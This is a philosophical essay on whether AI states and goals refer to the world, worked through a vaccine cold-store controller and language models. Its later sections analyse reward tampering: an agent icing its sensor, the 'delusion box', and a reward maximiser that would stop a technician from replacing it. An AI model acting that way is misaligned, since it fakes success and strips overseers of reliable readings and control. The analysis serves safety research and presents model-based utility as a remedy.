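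Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a stronger result for an idealised case. Suppose one network learns to give similar vectors to two photographs of the same scene, and another does the same with two captions. If the pairs in both sets connect the same states of the world, and each observation fully determines the state it shows, then under some further mathematical conditions the two networks learn the same arrangement of vectors, except for a rotation. Real captions leave out most of a scene, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. A text model they trained on this principle shared 18.4% of its ten nearest neighbours with a leading vision model, compared with 15.4% for a language model 660 times its size. Both figures are well above the 1% or so expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

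Even partial agreement can be enough to match words with images when nobody has said which go together. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged each model's vectors for categories such as cats and aeroplanes, then searched for the pairing that best aligned the similarities in a vision model with those in a language model. They tested 33 vision models and 27 language models. The method worked for some sets of categories, but they warn that it can't be guaranteed for an arbitrary set. Balestriero and LeCun report that a similar method, using their text model, put the correct label among its first five guesses for 64% of images from 100 categories.

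Other researchers have done similar things within text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates one model's text embeddings into another's without paired examples. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) reports that a model can infer the role of each symbol in text whose symbols have been randomly swapped, given enough of that text.

These results do not prove that structure alone can fix what a symbol stands for, because in each case the method matches one set of representations with another. A vision model's state for cats is already causally connected to cats through photographs, and matching the word "cat" to that state may extend the connection to the word. If neither set had any connection to cats, matching them would not create one.

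### Three rooms and a permutation

Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives the classic argument that structure can't fix reference. An example with three rooms in a cold store is enough to prove the central result. Room $a$ is at 9 °C, $b$ at 5 °C and $c$ at 3 °C. A controller's log uses three names and two predicates, "is too warm" (above 8 °C) and "is colder than".

The rooms can be arranged in a circle, so that $a$ comes before $b$, $b$ before $c$, and $c$ before $a$. In a deviant interpretation, each name refers to the room after the one it usually names. "Too warm" applies to a room if the room before it is above 8 °C. "Colder than" holds between two rooms if the room before the first is colder than the room before the second.

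| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Deviant interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Room 1" | $a$ | $b$ |
| "Room 2" | $b$ | $c$ |
| "Room 3" | $c$ | $a$ |
| "is too warm" | true of $a$ | true of $b$ |
| "is colder than" | $(b,a)$, $(c,a)$, $(c,b)$ | $(c,b)$, $(a,b)$, $(a,c)$ |

"Room 1 is too warm" is true on the ordinary interpretation because $a$ is above 8 °C. It is also true on the deviant interpretation, because "Room 1" refers to $b$ and the room before $b$ is above 8 °C. "Room 1 is colder than Room 2" is false on both interpretations.

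The same holds for every sentence in the log's language. Let $\pi$ be the permutation that moves each room to the next, $I$ the ordinary interpretation and $I^*$ the deviant one. A simple sentence applies a predicate $P$ to names $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, and

$$(I(t_1), \ldots, I(t_n)) \in I(P) \iff (\pi(I(t_1)), \ldots, \pi(I(t_n))) \in \pi[I(P)]$$

The left side is the condition for the sentence to be true under $I$, and the right side is the condition for it to be true under $I^*$. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" depend only on the truth values of their parts, so they keep their truth values too. The remaining cases are "every" and "some". A room $x$ satisfies a condition under $I$ exactly when $\pi(x)$ satisfies it under $I^*$. Since every room is $\pi(x)$ for some room $x$, every room satisfies the condition under $I$ if and only if every room does under $I^*$, and likewise for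 "some". The proof works for any number of objects and any permutation.

Waiting for the temperatures to change doesn't help. Whether a deviant predicate applies to a room depends on the actual temperature of the room before it, so the two interpretations agree on every sentence whatever the temperatures are. Adding the sentence "'Room 1' refers to room $a$" to the log doesn't help either, because "refers" and "room $a$" can have deviant interpretations too.

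The deviant interpretation is clearly wrong, since under it a room at 9 °C counts as colder than one at 5 °C. Putnam's challenge is to explain what makes it wrong. Neither the truth of all the sentences nor the inferences between them can explain this, because both interpretations preserve them.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) credits Russell with the view that science reveals only the structural properties of reality. Newman objected that if we know only that some relation with a certain structure holds among certain things, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are.

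Any three objects, such as trees in the hospital car park, can be paired with the three rooms. We can then define a relation that holds between two trees exactly when the first tree's room is colder than the second's. This relation exists in the mathematician's sense, in which a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, and it has the same structure as "colder than". So if having the same structure as some relation among some things were enough to represent them, three numbers in a controller would represent the trees just as much as they represent the rooms. Similarly, any 18 objects have a relation with exactly the structure of BERT's colour vectors.

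Abdou and colleagues' finding isn't trivial, however. They chose CIELAB before looking at the models, and its distances come from how people see colours. BERT's vectors could easily have failed to match it, as the shuffled colours did. But the researchers themselves chose that relation for the comparison. The match is good evidence that facts about colour shaped the text BERT learned from, though it doesn't explain why the vectors should be about colours rather than 18 other things.

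Once the relevant relation is fixed, structure can greatly narrow what the numbers could stand for, sometimes to one possibility. If the three numbers must follow the real temperature order, they can be paired with the rooms in only one way, since one room is warmest and another coldest. Blind matching works for the same reason. The researchers measure similarity in both models, and the similarities within some sets of categories are irregular enough that the sets can be matched in only one way. Compass directions are more symmetrical, so several pairings remain possible even with the right relation.

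### Preferring natural properties

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that some properties and relations, such as mass, mark real similarities between things, while others are arbitrary collections. He called the first kind natural and allowed that naturalness comes in degrees. On his view, when several interpretations fit a language equally well, the correct one assigns the language's predicates properties and relations that are more natural. "Colder than" is much more natural than "is preceded by a room colder than the one that precedes", so his view rules out the deviant interpretation, and it rules out the relation between the trees for the same reason.

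Putnam can't reinterpret this constraint as he would another sentence of a theory because, if Lewis is right, what matters is how natural the properties are, whatever anyone says about them. Lewis's view does require an objective ranking of properties that doesn't depend on human interests, and many philosophers reject such a ranking.

Even if the ranking exists, it won't settle every case. North is no more natural than east, so the ranking can't distinguish GPT-3's compass from the rotated one. Nor can it distinguish between two adjacent cold rooms at the same temperature. The most natural interpretation may also misdescribe what a trained controller's states track, because those states may not correspond to anything a physicist would consider natural. Drug regulators, for example, chose the range from 2 to 8 °C for practical reasons.

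### Anchoring some of the terms

Another repair lets causal connections fix what some terms refer to and relies on structure for the others. For example, a thermometer in each room could tie "Room 1" to room $a$. Putnam replied that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted too. His critics answer, as Lewis did about naturalness, that the causal connection fixes reference, not the word "causes". Once all three names are tied to rooms, the truth or falsity of sentences like "Room 1 is too warm" determines which of those rooms "too warm" applies to, but not whether it applies to a fourth, unmentioned room.

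Balestriero and LeCun show how few anchors can be enough in their idealised case. If two networks' arrangements differ only by a rotation (which in their definition may include a reflection) in $k$ dimensions, then $k$ paired examples determine it, provided that they don't all lie in a smaller subspace. The compass has two dimensions, so two pairs are enough. If we tie only "north" to north, a mirror image that swaps east and west still fits, but tying "east" to east as well fixes all the other directions.

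Patel and Pavlick's prompts supplied anchors of this sort, at least for positions in a grid, but even with examples of several directions, GPT-3 labelled only 30% of the held-out directions correctly. If different networks give items the same neighbours but not the same distances, as Gröger and colleagues found, a few anchors will place nearby terms better than remote ones.

The larger problem is that structure no longer fixes reference on its own. Explaining what makes an anchor refer requires a causal theory or something like it. Rhee accepts this, and describes relational structure as the medium of a language model's reference, not a substitute for it. This role is plausible, because structure could explain how a model with a few connections to the world comes to have states about many things it has no separate connection to.

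### Requiring the system to use the resemblance

Some philosophers count a resemblance as representation only if the system exploits it. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes one such account, on which brain states represent their targets through structural similarities that the brain can exploit. Suppose a reinforcement learner for the three rooms has one activation per room, higher for warmer rooms, and sends the most cooling to the room with the highest activation. If an engineer swaps two of the activations, the cooling goes to the wrong room. The controller does well because its activations resemble the temperature order, whereas their resemblance to the invented relation among the trees explains nothing it does.

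Use also explains how a representation can be wrong, which resemblance alone does not. An inaccurate plan of the store may be an accurate plan of some other building, and we call it inaccurate only because someone uses it to find their way around the store. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly counts a network's activations as representations only if they carry information, are used, and can misrepresent.

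The evidence that models use their internal structure varies. Othello-GPT's moves changed when researchers edited its internal representation of the board. Patel and Pavlick's results suggest that GPT-3 relied on its structure of directions to answer. Abdou and colleagues did not test whether language models rely on the colour structure they found. Even if the models do rely on it, a critic can object that a model trained to predict text represents only patterns in writing.

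This repair seems more promising than Lewis's because it relies on something experiments can test. But its defenders have to explain what counts as using a resemblance successfully, which brings back the questions about selection and function that a purely structural theory was supposed to avoid. The repair may also leave more than one candidate for what the numbers stand for. If the air around each probe is warmest where the vaccines are warmest, the controller's activations resemble both sets of temperatures, and both resemblances help the controller succeed.

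### Meaning without reference

It might be better to accept that structure doesn't fix reference, but deny that meaning needs reference. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning comes from conceptual role, which is how a state relates to a system's other internal states. On this view, a model grasps something of what "compressor" means if its state for the word is suitably related to its states for cooling, electricity and breakdowns. We have to examine those relations to find out what a model means, because we can't determine it from the architecture alone.

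Conceptual roles explain some things that reference does not. "Sherlock Holmes" has a meaning although it refers to no real person. "Cold Room 2" and "the room with the flu vaccine" may refer to the same room, but someone who doesn't know this will draw different conclusions from each phrase. A language agent that draws the right conclusions from a log has an ability worth explaining, whether or not its states refer to anything.

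Putnam's result may even seem to make reference unnecessary for having a goal. On both interpretations of the log, "Room 1 is not too warm" is true exactly when room $a$ is at 8 °C or below. So an agent with the goal of making that sentence true would be aiming at the same outcome on either interpretation. Which outcome an agent aims at depends on the circumstances that would satisfy the whole goal, and these could be definite even if the reference of each part were not.

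But Putnam's proof starts from an ordinary interpretation that already connects the sentences to particular rooms, and relations among internal states don't provide one. Suppose two hospitals, in Leeds and Bristol, have identical cold stores run by copies of the same language agent, and the copies have so far received identical logs. Each copy has a state it would express as "Keep Cold Room 2 below 8 °C", and the two states have the same conceptual role. If the compressor in Leeds then fails and the room warms past 8 °C, the Leeds agent's goal is no longer met, but the Bristol agent's still is. Since the two states had the same conceptual role, something other than that role must make each goal about its own room.

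A defender of conceptual roles can extend them beyond the agent's internal states. For the Leeds agent, a broader role could include its connections to the thermometer in Leeds that supplies its readings and the compressor there that receives its commands. This would distinguish the two goals, but only by adding causal connections to the account. Without them, nothing would determine which hospital's vaccines the agent was trying to keep cold, even if its reasoning were faultless.

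## Whether a state is about the sensor reading or the thing sensed

A causal connection can make an agent's goal concern the cold store in Leeds and not the one in Bristol, but the connection has many links. The air in the room warms the tip of the probe, the probe changes a voltage, a circuit turns the voltage into the number 8.7, and the number changes an activation inside the controller. The activation carries information about each link. If it has content, a theory of content has to explain which link it is about. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content.

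### The frog and the pellet

The standard example is a frog. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) uses a simplified version in which a cell in the frog's retina fires when a fly passes, and the frog's tongue darts to a particular spot. The frog will also snap at a small dark pellet on the end of a fine wire. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the cell's firing represents.

People often confuse two questions about the frog. The first is whether the firing represents the property of being a fly, being food, or being small, dark and moving. The pellet has only the last property. The second is how far from the frog's senses the represented thing is, since the firing might represent only the pattern of light and shadow on the retina. Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that people who argue about flies and food have already assumed that the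 frog represents something outside itself.

A further difficulty is the disjunction problem, which already arose for the frog whose state would represent "fly or bee". We can join any two candidates with "or", and correlation can't rule this out, because a state $R$ is always at least as good evidence for a disjunction as for either part:

$$P(C_1 \lor C_2 \mid R) \ge P(C_1 \mid R)$$

A history of selection also does not settle whether a state is about the sensor reading or the thing sensed. Frogs that responded to flies ate better, but they responded to flies by responding to shadows on their retinas, so selection favoured both responses.

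### Several routes to one thing

Dretske thought that for some organisms, the question of whether a state is about the sensor reading or the thing sensed has no answer. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria are then mistaken if their magnets represent low oxygen, but not if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field. They have only one way of detecting low oxygen, so nothing favours saying that the magnets represent low oxygen rather than the direction of the field.

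The answer seems different when there are two ways to detect something. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Suppose that either alone is enough to produce the same internal state. That state seems to be about the snake, which is the common source of the image on the retina and the sound of the rattle, rather than about the image or the sound, because each can produce the state without the other.

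A controller can go further and combine its routes. Suppose that the cold store has two thermometers, and the controller only needs to know whether the room is cold or warm. Before it takes any readings, each is equally likely. Thermometer A is right 90% of the time and thermometer B 80%, and their errors are independent. If both indicate cold, the probability that the room is cold is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.36}{0.37} \approx 0.97$$

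The same calculation gives the other cases:

| Thermometer A | Thermometer B | How often this happens | Probability that the room is cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | cold | 37% | 0.97 |
| cold | warm | 13% | 0.69 |
| warm | cold | 13% | 0.31 |
| warm | warm | 37% | 0.03 |

An activation that takes the values in the last column has a correlation of 0.84 with whether the room is cold, compared with 0.80 for A's reading and 0.60 for B's. It does better than A alone because B's reading helps to show when A is wrong. The gain is modest, and it disappears if the controller has to give a yes-or-no answer, since A outweighs B whenever they disagree. With a third thermometer as good as B, the other two together could outweigh A. If only A indicated cold, the probability that the room was cold would be 0.36.

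A fixed loop with one thermometer has nothing like this. A state that depends only on A's reading matches that reading perfectly, but it matches the room's temperature only as well as the reading does. As with the bacteria, the way the state varies gives no reason to say that it is about the room.

But two thermometers don't settle the matter either. The combined activation correlates at 0.96 with A's reading, more strongly than with the room's temperature, and the two readings together determine it completely. If a state were about whatever it correlated with most strongly, this one would still be about readings. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* argues that purely informational theories go wrong in this way, by picking the wrong link in the causal chain. The argument from several routes must instead rest on the fact that the room's temperature explains why these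 two readings belong together.

It also matters where the routes meet. If both probes hang beside the door, their common source is the air there, and the far shelves may be at a different temperature. If one faulty power supply can distort both readings, their errors are no longer independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence.

### A list of inputs

A critic can say that the rat's state is about a disjunction, "this kind of image or that kind of sound". Similarly, the controller's activation is above 0.5 exactly when both thermometers indicate cold or only A does, so perhaps it represents only that disjunction of readings.

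Dretske replied that some animals can learn new ways to detect the same thing. If a certain smell tends to accompany snakes, the rat may come to respond to the smell as well. The list of images, sounds and smells it responds to could then change, while the snake stays the same. Garson improves on this reply, which suggests that the state has a changing content, the current list, as well as a fixed one, the snake. On Garson's view, the list is never the state's content, because no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to that list. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the animal learns.

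We can't explain why the rat learned that smell and not another without mentioning snakes. A critic could still read Garson's phrase "whatever sensory stimuli the association mechanism happens to recruit" as a description of the content, which would then involve only stimuli, but this reading leaves out that explanation.

A more serious problem is that the reply covers too few cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes, it seems to imply that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, and Dretske later seems to have stopped requiring learning for all content. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that appealing to learning does not guarantee that misrepresentation is possible. For the cold store, the reply would favour a controller that keeps learning over one with frozen weights, even if the two currently behave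 identically. If the hospital fits a door sensor, only the learning controller can discover that an open door means a warmer room.

### Perceptual constancy

A tennis ball looks roughly the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows rapidly. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge treated it as the defining feature of perception. On his view, a sensory state represents something only if a constancy mechanism produces it, and simpler systems merely register information.

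*Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) uses constancy to solve the problem of distal content. A toad has cells that respond to a worm-like object 1 cm high, whether it takes up 2 or 32 degrees of the toad's field of view. An object of that size is present every time the cells respond normally, though the kind of image it produces varies.

Constancy requires some processing because the signal mixes several causes. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how brightly the surface is lit, how much light it reflects and how much of that light passes through the space in between. A white object in dim light can send the eye as much light as a grey one in bright light, so the visual system has to separate the object's colour from the lighting.

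The cold store can present a similar problem with only one thermometer. Suppose the probe hangs in the cooling unit's airstream and so reads low whenever the compressor is running. A controller that allowed for this might enter the same state at a reading of 4 °C with the compressor on and 5.5 °C with it off. That state would track the room's temperature better than the reading does. The controller's ability to distinguish changes in the room from changes in the conditions of measurement is therefore what matters, and a second sensor is only one way to provide it.

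Constancy faces the disjunction problem too, since we could list all the images that make the toad's cells respond. Schulte adds that a state represents the most natural, or least disjunctive, of its normal causes. Garson calls this addition ad hoc. He also objects that constancy, which usually works within a single sense, is just a special case of Dretske's idea that many inputs lead to one state. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) defends the proposal against Garson's criticisms.

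Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, raises two other problems. A capacity for constancy doesn't help if conditions never varied during selection, because one kind of proximal signal was then always present. Even where conditions did vary, he argues from the details of colour vision that some proximal stimulation can be common to all the normal cases. The first problem clearly applies to trained controllers. If the compressor never switched off during training, a state that would have corrected for the air stream never had to.

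### What the state's users need

Millikan instead asks what the systems that use a state need to succeed. The frog's prey-catching system uses the cell's firing to feed the frog. Shadows on the retina don't feed a frog, so for the system to succeed, the firing must correspond to food where the tongue lands. On this view, the firing represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

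Millikan's account does not require several routes. The bacteria's magnets can indicate low oxygen because low oxygen is what the bacteria need. Similarly, the single reading in a fixed loop can be about the room if the loop does its job only when the reading matches the room. (The engineers gave the loop that job, so this content may be derived.)

A drawback of Millikan's account is that a state may represent something the animal is not sensitive to. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, creatures that enjoy seeing red and so climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. Selection favours the state that red things produce in them only because the climb keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's account therefore implies that the state represents the absence of snorfs. Yet a kimu may never have met a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among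 a crowd of snorfs, the kimu would happily walk over to it. Millikan accepts this result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red.

Neander ties representation more closely to what the animal can detect. In her view, a perceptual state represents the cause that the system has the function of responding to. A toad's cells respond to a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm, but not to food that doesn't look or move like one. She therefore holds that such cells represent visible features and not food, and on her view the frog is right about the pellet. It can still be wrong in other cases, as when frogs with certain brain injuries snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

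Neander argues that visual states represent objects rather than retinal patterns because the visual system responds to the patterns as a means of responding to the objects, and not the other way round. Schulte objects that this principle can imply that perception represents hidden properties, although Neander wanted it to represent only surface features. Suppose that some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolve to catch the red ones because they need potassium. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, so Neander's principle implies that the toad sees the insect as rich in potassium.

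These accounts differ in the cold store case because the vaccines play hardly any part in causing the sensor reading. The air warms the probe and, separately, the vials. Neander's requirement of a causal response suggests that the state is about the air. Millikan's account allows the state to be about the vials if success means keeping them cold. In Dennis Stampe's earlier barometer example, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, a fall in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. The barometer represents the storm although the storm did not cause the reading.

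### Which correlation explains success

On Shea's account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with that state most directly explains how the system succeeds at its task, such as catching flies. The frog's cell may correlate more tightly with a retinal pattern than with flies, but that correlation helps to explain how the frog catches flies only because the pattern correlates with flies. The cell's correlation with the fly's location explains the frog's success more directly, without this extra step.

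This gives a reason to set aside the 0.96 correlation in the two-thermometer case. If the controller's task is to keep the room cold, the activation's 0.84 correlation with the room's temperature directly explains the controller's success. We can check this by breaking one connection at a time. If the activation kept following A's readings after they stopped following the room's temperature, the controller would start to fail. If engineers replaced A with a different kind of sensor and the activation still followed the room's temperature, the controller would keep working. We can set aside the disjunction of readings for the same reason, since the readings are relevant to the task only because they correlate with the temperature.

 

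The reply depends on the controller's task, though. If its task were only to keep the readings low, its correlation with the readings would explain its success directly, so the same question arises about goals. A task also has to be what Shea calls a robust outcome, one that a system produces in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this standard, but one that also responds to light just meets it. A loop with one thermometer is borderline, because it has a single kind of input but can cool the room from many starting temperatures.

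Shea accepts that some contents stay unsettled. Nothing about the frog decides between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he thinks we should expect this of simple systems. In a cold store where the air and the vials always warmed together, there might likewise be no answer to whether the activation was about the air or the vials. Frances Egan raises a more basic objection, which Shea (2019) reports in his replies to reviewers. She argues that his account has an unrecognised pragmatic element and leaves contents with no explanatory role. The two-thermometer case suggests a partial answer to the second criticism, because an engineer who knows that the activation follows the room can work out which sensors she could replace without harm.

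### Paris, or text about Paris

For a language model, the chain runs from the city of Paris to people who have visited or read about it, to what they wrote, to tokens, and then to activations. A state that becomes active when the model reads about Paris might be about the city, text about the city, or just the word "Paris".

The word is the easiest candidate to exclude as what the state is about, because Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for a concept in several languages. These features fit the many-to-one pattern that Dretske described, and the list of inputs is open-ended, since people can always write new descriptions of the city.

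For a model trained only on text, it is harder to rule out that a state is about writing on Paris rather than the city itself, because all the model's information about Paris comes from human writing. If thousands of websites copy the same wrong opening date for a museum there, the model gains almost nothing from their number because their errors are not independent, and its state will match the published date rather than the actual one.

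A photograph of the Eiffel Tower connects a model to the tower without depending on what anyone has written about it. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers found features for particular entities in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that respond across languages and to images as well as text. If a feature responds to both photographs of the tower and text about it, those inputs more plausibly have the tower in common than any kind of text, although Coelho Mollo and Millière's warning about patterns of pixels still applies.

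Shea's test gives different results for different kinds of training. When the task is to predict text, the correlation between the model's states and patterns in writing directly explains its success, and the copied date counts as a good prediction. When the task is to give true answers or to book a train that goes to Paris, the model succeeds only if its states correspond to the city, and the copied date is an error. So there is less reason to think a model's states are about the city if it has only learned to predict text than if its training also rewarded getting facts right.

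Researchers recovered the locations of cities from Llama-2's internal states. This is some evidence that the states are about the cities rather than the text, since latitude is a property of places. But a state can carry information about latitude because writers mention nearby places together, so the recovery alone doesn't show whether the model's success depends on the state's correlation with the city or with the text.

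A language agent in the cold store could provide better evidence. Suppose the log shows 5 °C, and a technician then notes that there is ice on the probe and the vials feel warm. If the agent still reports the reading as 5 °C but raises its estimate of the room's temperature and turns up the compressor, it is treating the reading and the room differently. Researchers could look for two internal states, one that stays at 5 and one that changes with the technician's note. Shea thinks that states a system uses differently will usually, though not always, differ in content. If the agent had both states, it would be hard to argue that both were only about the reading.

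## Goals about input signals and goals about the world

A controller might have one state for the thermometer reading and another for the temperature of the room, and still act only to control the reading. So someone who accepts that machines can have states about the world can fall back on the claim that their goals never reach beyond their own inputs. The usual argument starts from how engineers train them:

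1. Engineers train a controller with a reward, which a computer calculates from sensor readings.
2. If a signal shapes a system during training, the system's goal is to obtain that signal.
3. So the controller's goal is a high reward, or the readings that produce one, and not cold vaccines.

There is good reason to doubt premise 2, which is a claim about training. But many people find the conclusion plausible before they think about training, because they can't see what a machine that receives only numbers could have preferences about, other than numbers. Formal work on agents gives a fairly clear answer.

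### Utility over observations and over states

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose that an agent has taken actions $a_1, \ldots, a_t$ and received observations $o_1, \ldots, o_t$. Its history $h$ is the whole record of both. A utility over observations depends only on what came in:

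$$u(h) = g(o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

For the cold store, $g$ could be the share of readings between 2 and 8 °C.

A utility over states also needs a model $q$ of the environment, which describes how hidden states (such as the temperature on each shelf) change and how they produce observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defines it as

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

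Here $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states. The agent works out the probability of each sequence, given its history and its model, and averages the sequences' utilities weighted by these probabilities.

Both formulas take only the agent's own record as input. The first scores the readings themselves, while the second uses them as evidence about something else and scores that. So a machine that receives only numbers can still rank outcomes by the temperature of a room, as long as its model has a state for it.

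AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the pure case of a utility over observations. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones:

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-|q|}$$

where $|q|$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful in theory because it removes every limit on intelligence. Its reward is one of the numbers in its observation, and its utility at each step is simply that number. Some of the programs it considers might simulate the whole cold store down to the last vial, yet AIXI uses them only to predict its observations and rewards. It could predict the fate of the vaccines superbly without preferring, for their own sake, that they stay cold.

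### Icing the sensor

Suppose the cold-store controller can either cool the room or ice the sensor. Cooling the room lowers an agent's utility by 0.10 and gives a 0.95 chance that the temperature and the reading are both in range. Icing the sensor lowers it by only 0.01 and guarantees that the reading is in range, but leaves a 0.10 chance that the temperature is. One agent gains a utility of 1 if the reading is in range, and another gains 1 if the temperature is.

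| | Cooling the room | Icing the sensor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility over the reading | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 1.00 − 0.01 = 0.99 | icing |
| Utility over the temperature | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 | cooling |

The two agents agree about all the facts. Both expect the vaccines to get warm if there is ice on the sensor, so the agent that ices it isn't making a mistake about the room.

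Another agent might ice the sensor by mistake. Suppose its utility depends on the temperature, but it wrongly believes that ice on the sensor gives a 0.97 chance of a cold room. Icing then scores 0.96, so the agent chooses it. If it learned that the vials were warm, it would change its choice, whereas the agent whose utility depends on the reading would not.

If icing is impossible, the first two agents behave the same way. Suppose the only alternative to cooling is to do nothing, which carries no penalty and gives a 0.10 chance that both the temperature and the reading are in range. Both agents score this option at 0.10 and cooling at 0.85. If the reading matches the temperature no matter what the controller does, the two utility functions give every option the same score, so watching an agent's choices cannot show which function it has. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*,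 a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why this matters in practice, since identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

Even passing the icing test doesn't show that an agent cares mainly about the temperature. Suppose an agent's utility puts a weight $w$ on the temperature and $1 - w$ on the reading. Cooling still scores 0.85, and icing scores $0.99 - 0.90w$, so the agent cools the room if $w$ is above about 0.16. An agent that passes the test could therefore care five times as much about the reading as about the temperature.

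### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask what agents like AIXI would do if they could alter their own inputs. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment, which the agent can program to turn each observation into any other before receiving it. Putting ice on a thermometer is a crude version of this, since it lowers the reading without cooling the whole room.

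A reward-maximising agent would program the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists, so let $p$ be its probability that it does, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1 - p)$, even if we assume that a world without the box would provide perfect rewards. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

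$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work brings an average of 0.85, as cooling does in the cold store, the threshold is about 0.87. Exploration can raise the agent's confidence past that.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. An agent that checks its goal against its observations would fake the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its next observation would feed itself something predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises as it rules out hypotheses about its environment, would not keep using the box, because it can't learn about the environment from faked observations. Its utility also depends only on its history, so such a utility doesn't always lead an agent to cut itself off from the world. But its goal doesn't include preserving the vaccines, so it might let them spoil to see what happens.

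In another scenario, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reward maximiser then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it will keep receiving perfect rewards only if its code stays intact. A cold-store controller in this position would have reason to stop a technician from replacing it or removing the ice. So even if its ultimate goal concerns only its input, its plans have to concern ice, technicians and the power supply. The claim that a machine's goals concern only its inputs fits the reward maximiser best, but even there it is true only of what the machine pursues for its own sake.

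### Hibbard's alternative

Hibbard's solution is to give the agent a utility function over states of a model it learns. He got the idea partly from thinking about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be happy there. He judges whether they are happy from his mental picture of the house, not from what he senses at that moment.

The environment in Hibbard's first worked example has three variables, each true or false, that run through a repeating cycle of seven combinations. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes only two of the variables, and its utility is 1 whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite both of its observations. Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned the right model, it will leave its observations alone.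 If it overwrote them, it would miss the random changes, lose track of the third variable and match it less often.

The proof relies on those random changes. Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable environment, the agent would no longer need observations once it had an accurate model. The temperature-based agent in the cold store has a more direct reason to avoid the ice, which is that its model predicts a warm room.

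For any of this to work, the agent's history must include its own actions. A reading of 5 °C after cooling is good evidence that the room is cold. The same reading after icing leaves the probability at 0.10, because the agent has a record of what it did to the sensor. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds this into its definitions by separating three quantities: the true utility $u^*(s)$ of a state $s$, an inner reward $\check{r}$, and the reward the agent observes,

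$$r = d_s(\check{r})$$

The function $d_s$ represents any distortion between the inner reward and the observed one, and it depends on the state of the world. If someone has set the sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ maps every inner reward to 1. An agent can therefore represent a broken or tampered-with sensor as another fact about the environment and take it into account.

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his approach with examples and doesn't prove that it works for agents in general. The agent also needs a good model, since with a false one it may ice the sensor by mistake. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a reasonable answer to the practical worry. It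 also helps with the philosophical one, because someone who makes that mistake still has a goal about his hair.

### Whether the goal is only about the model

A deeper objection starts from Hibbard's own statement that the utility function in his example refers to a variable in the agent's model rather than one in the actual environment. A critic can conclude that the temperature-based agent's goal is only for a number in its memory to be between 2 and 8. On this view, Hibbard has moved the goal from the sensor to somewhere further inside the machine.

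We can test this by supposing that the controller could overwrite its memory so that the number for the temperature stayed at 5 forever. It would evaluate this plan with its current model, which predicts that the room will get warm while the number stays the same, so the plan would score badly. Abram Demski describes agents of this type in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. They assess a plan with their current utility function and don't try to predict what that function will output afterwards. Hibbard also argues that, under some common assumptions, agents won't choose to change their own utility functions. The controller chooses based on the temperature it predicts for the room, and its future memory matters only as a means of controlling that temperature.

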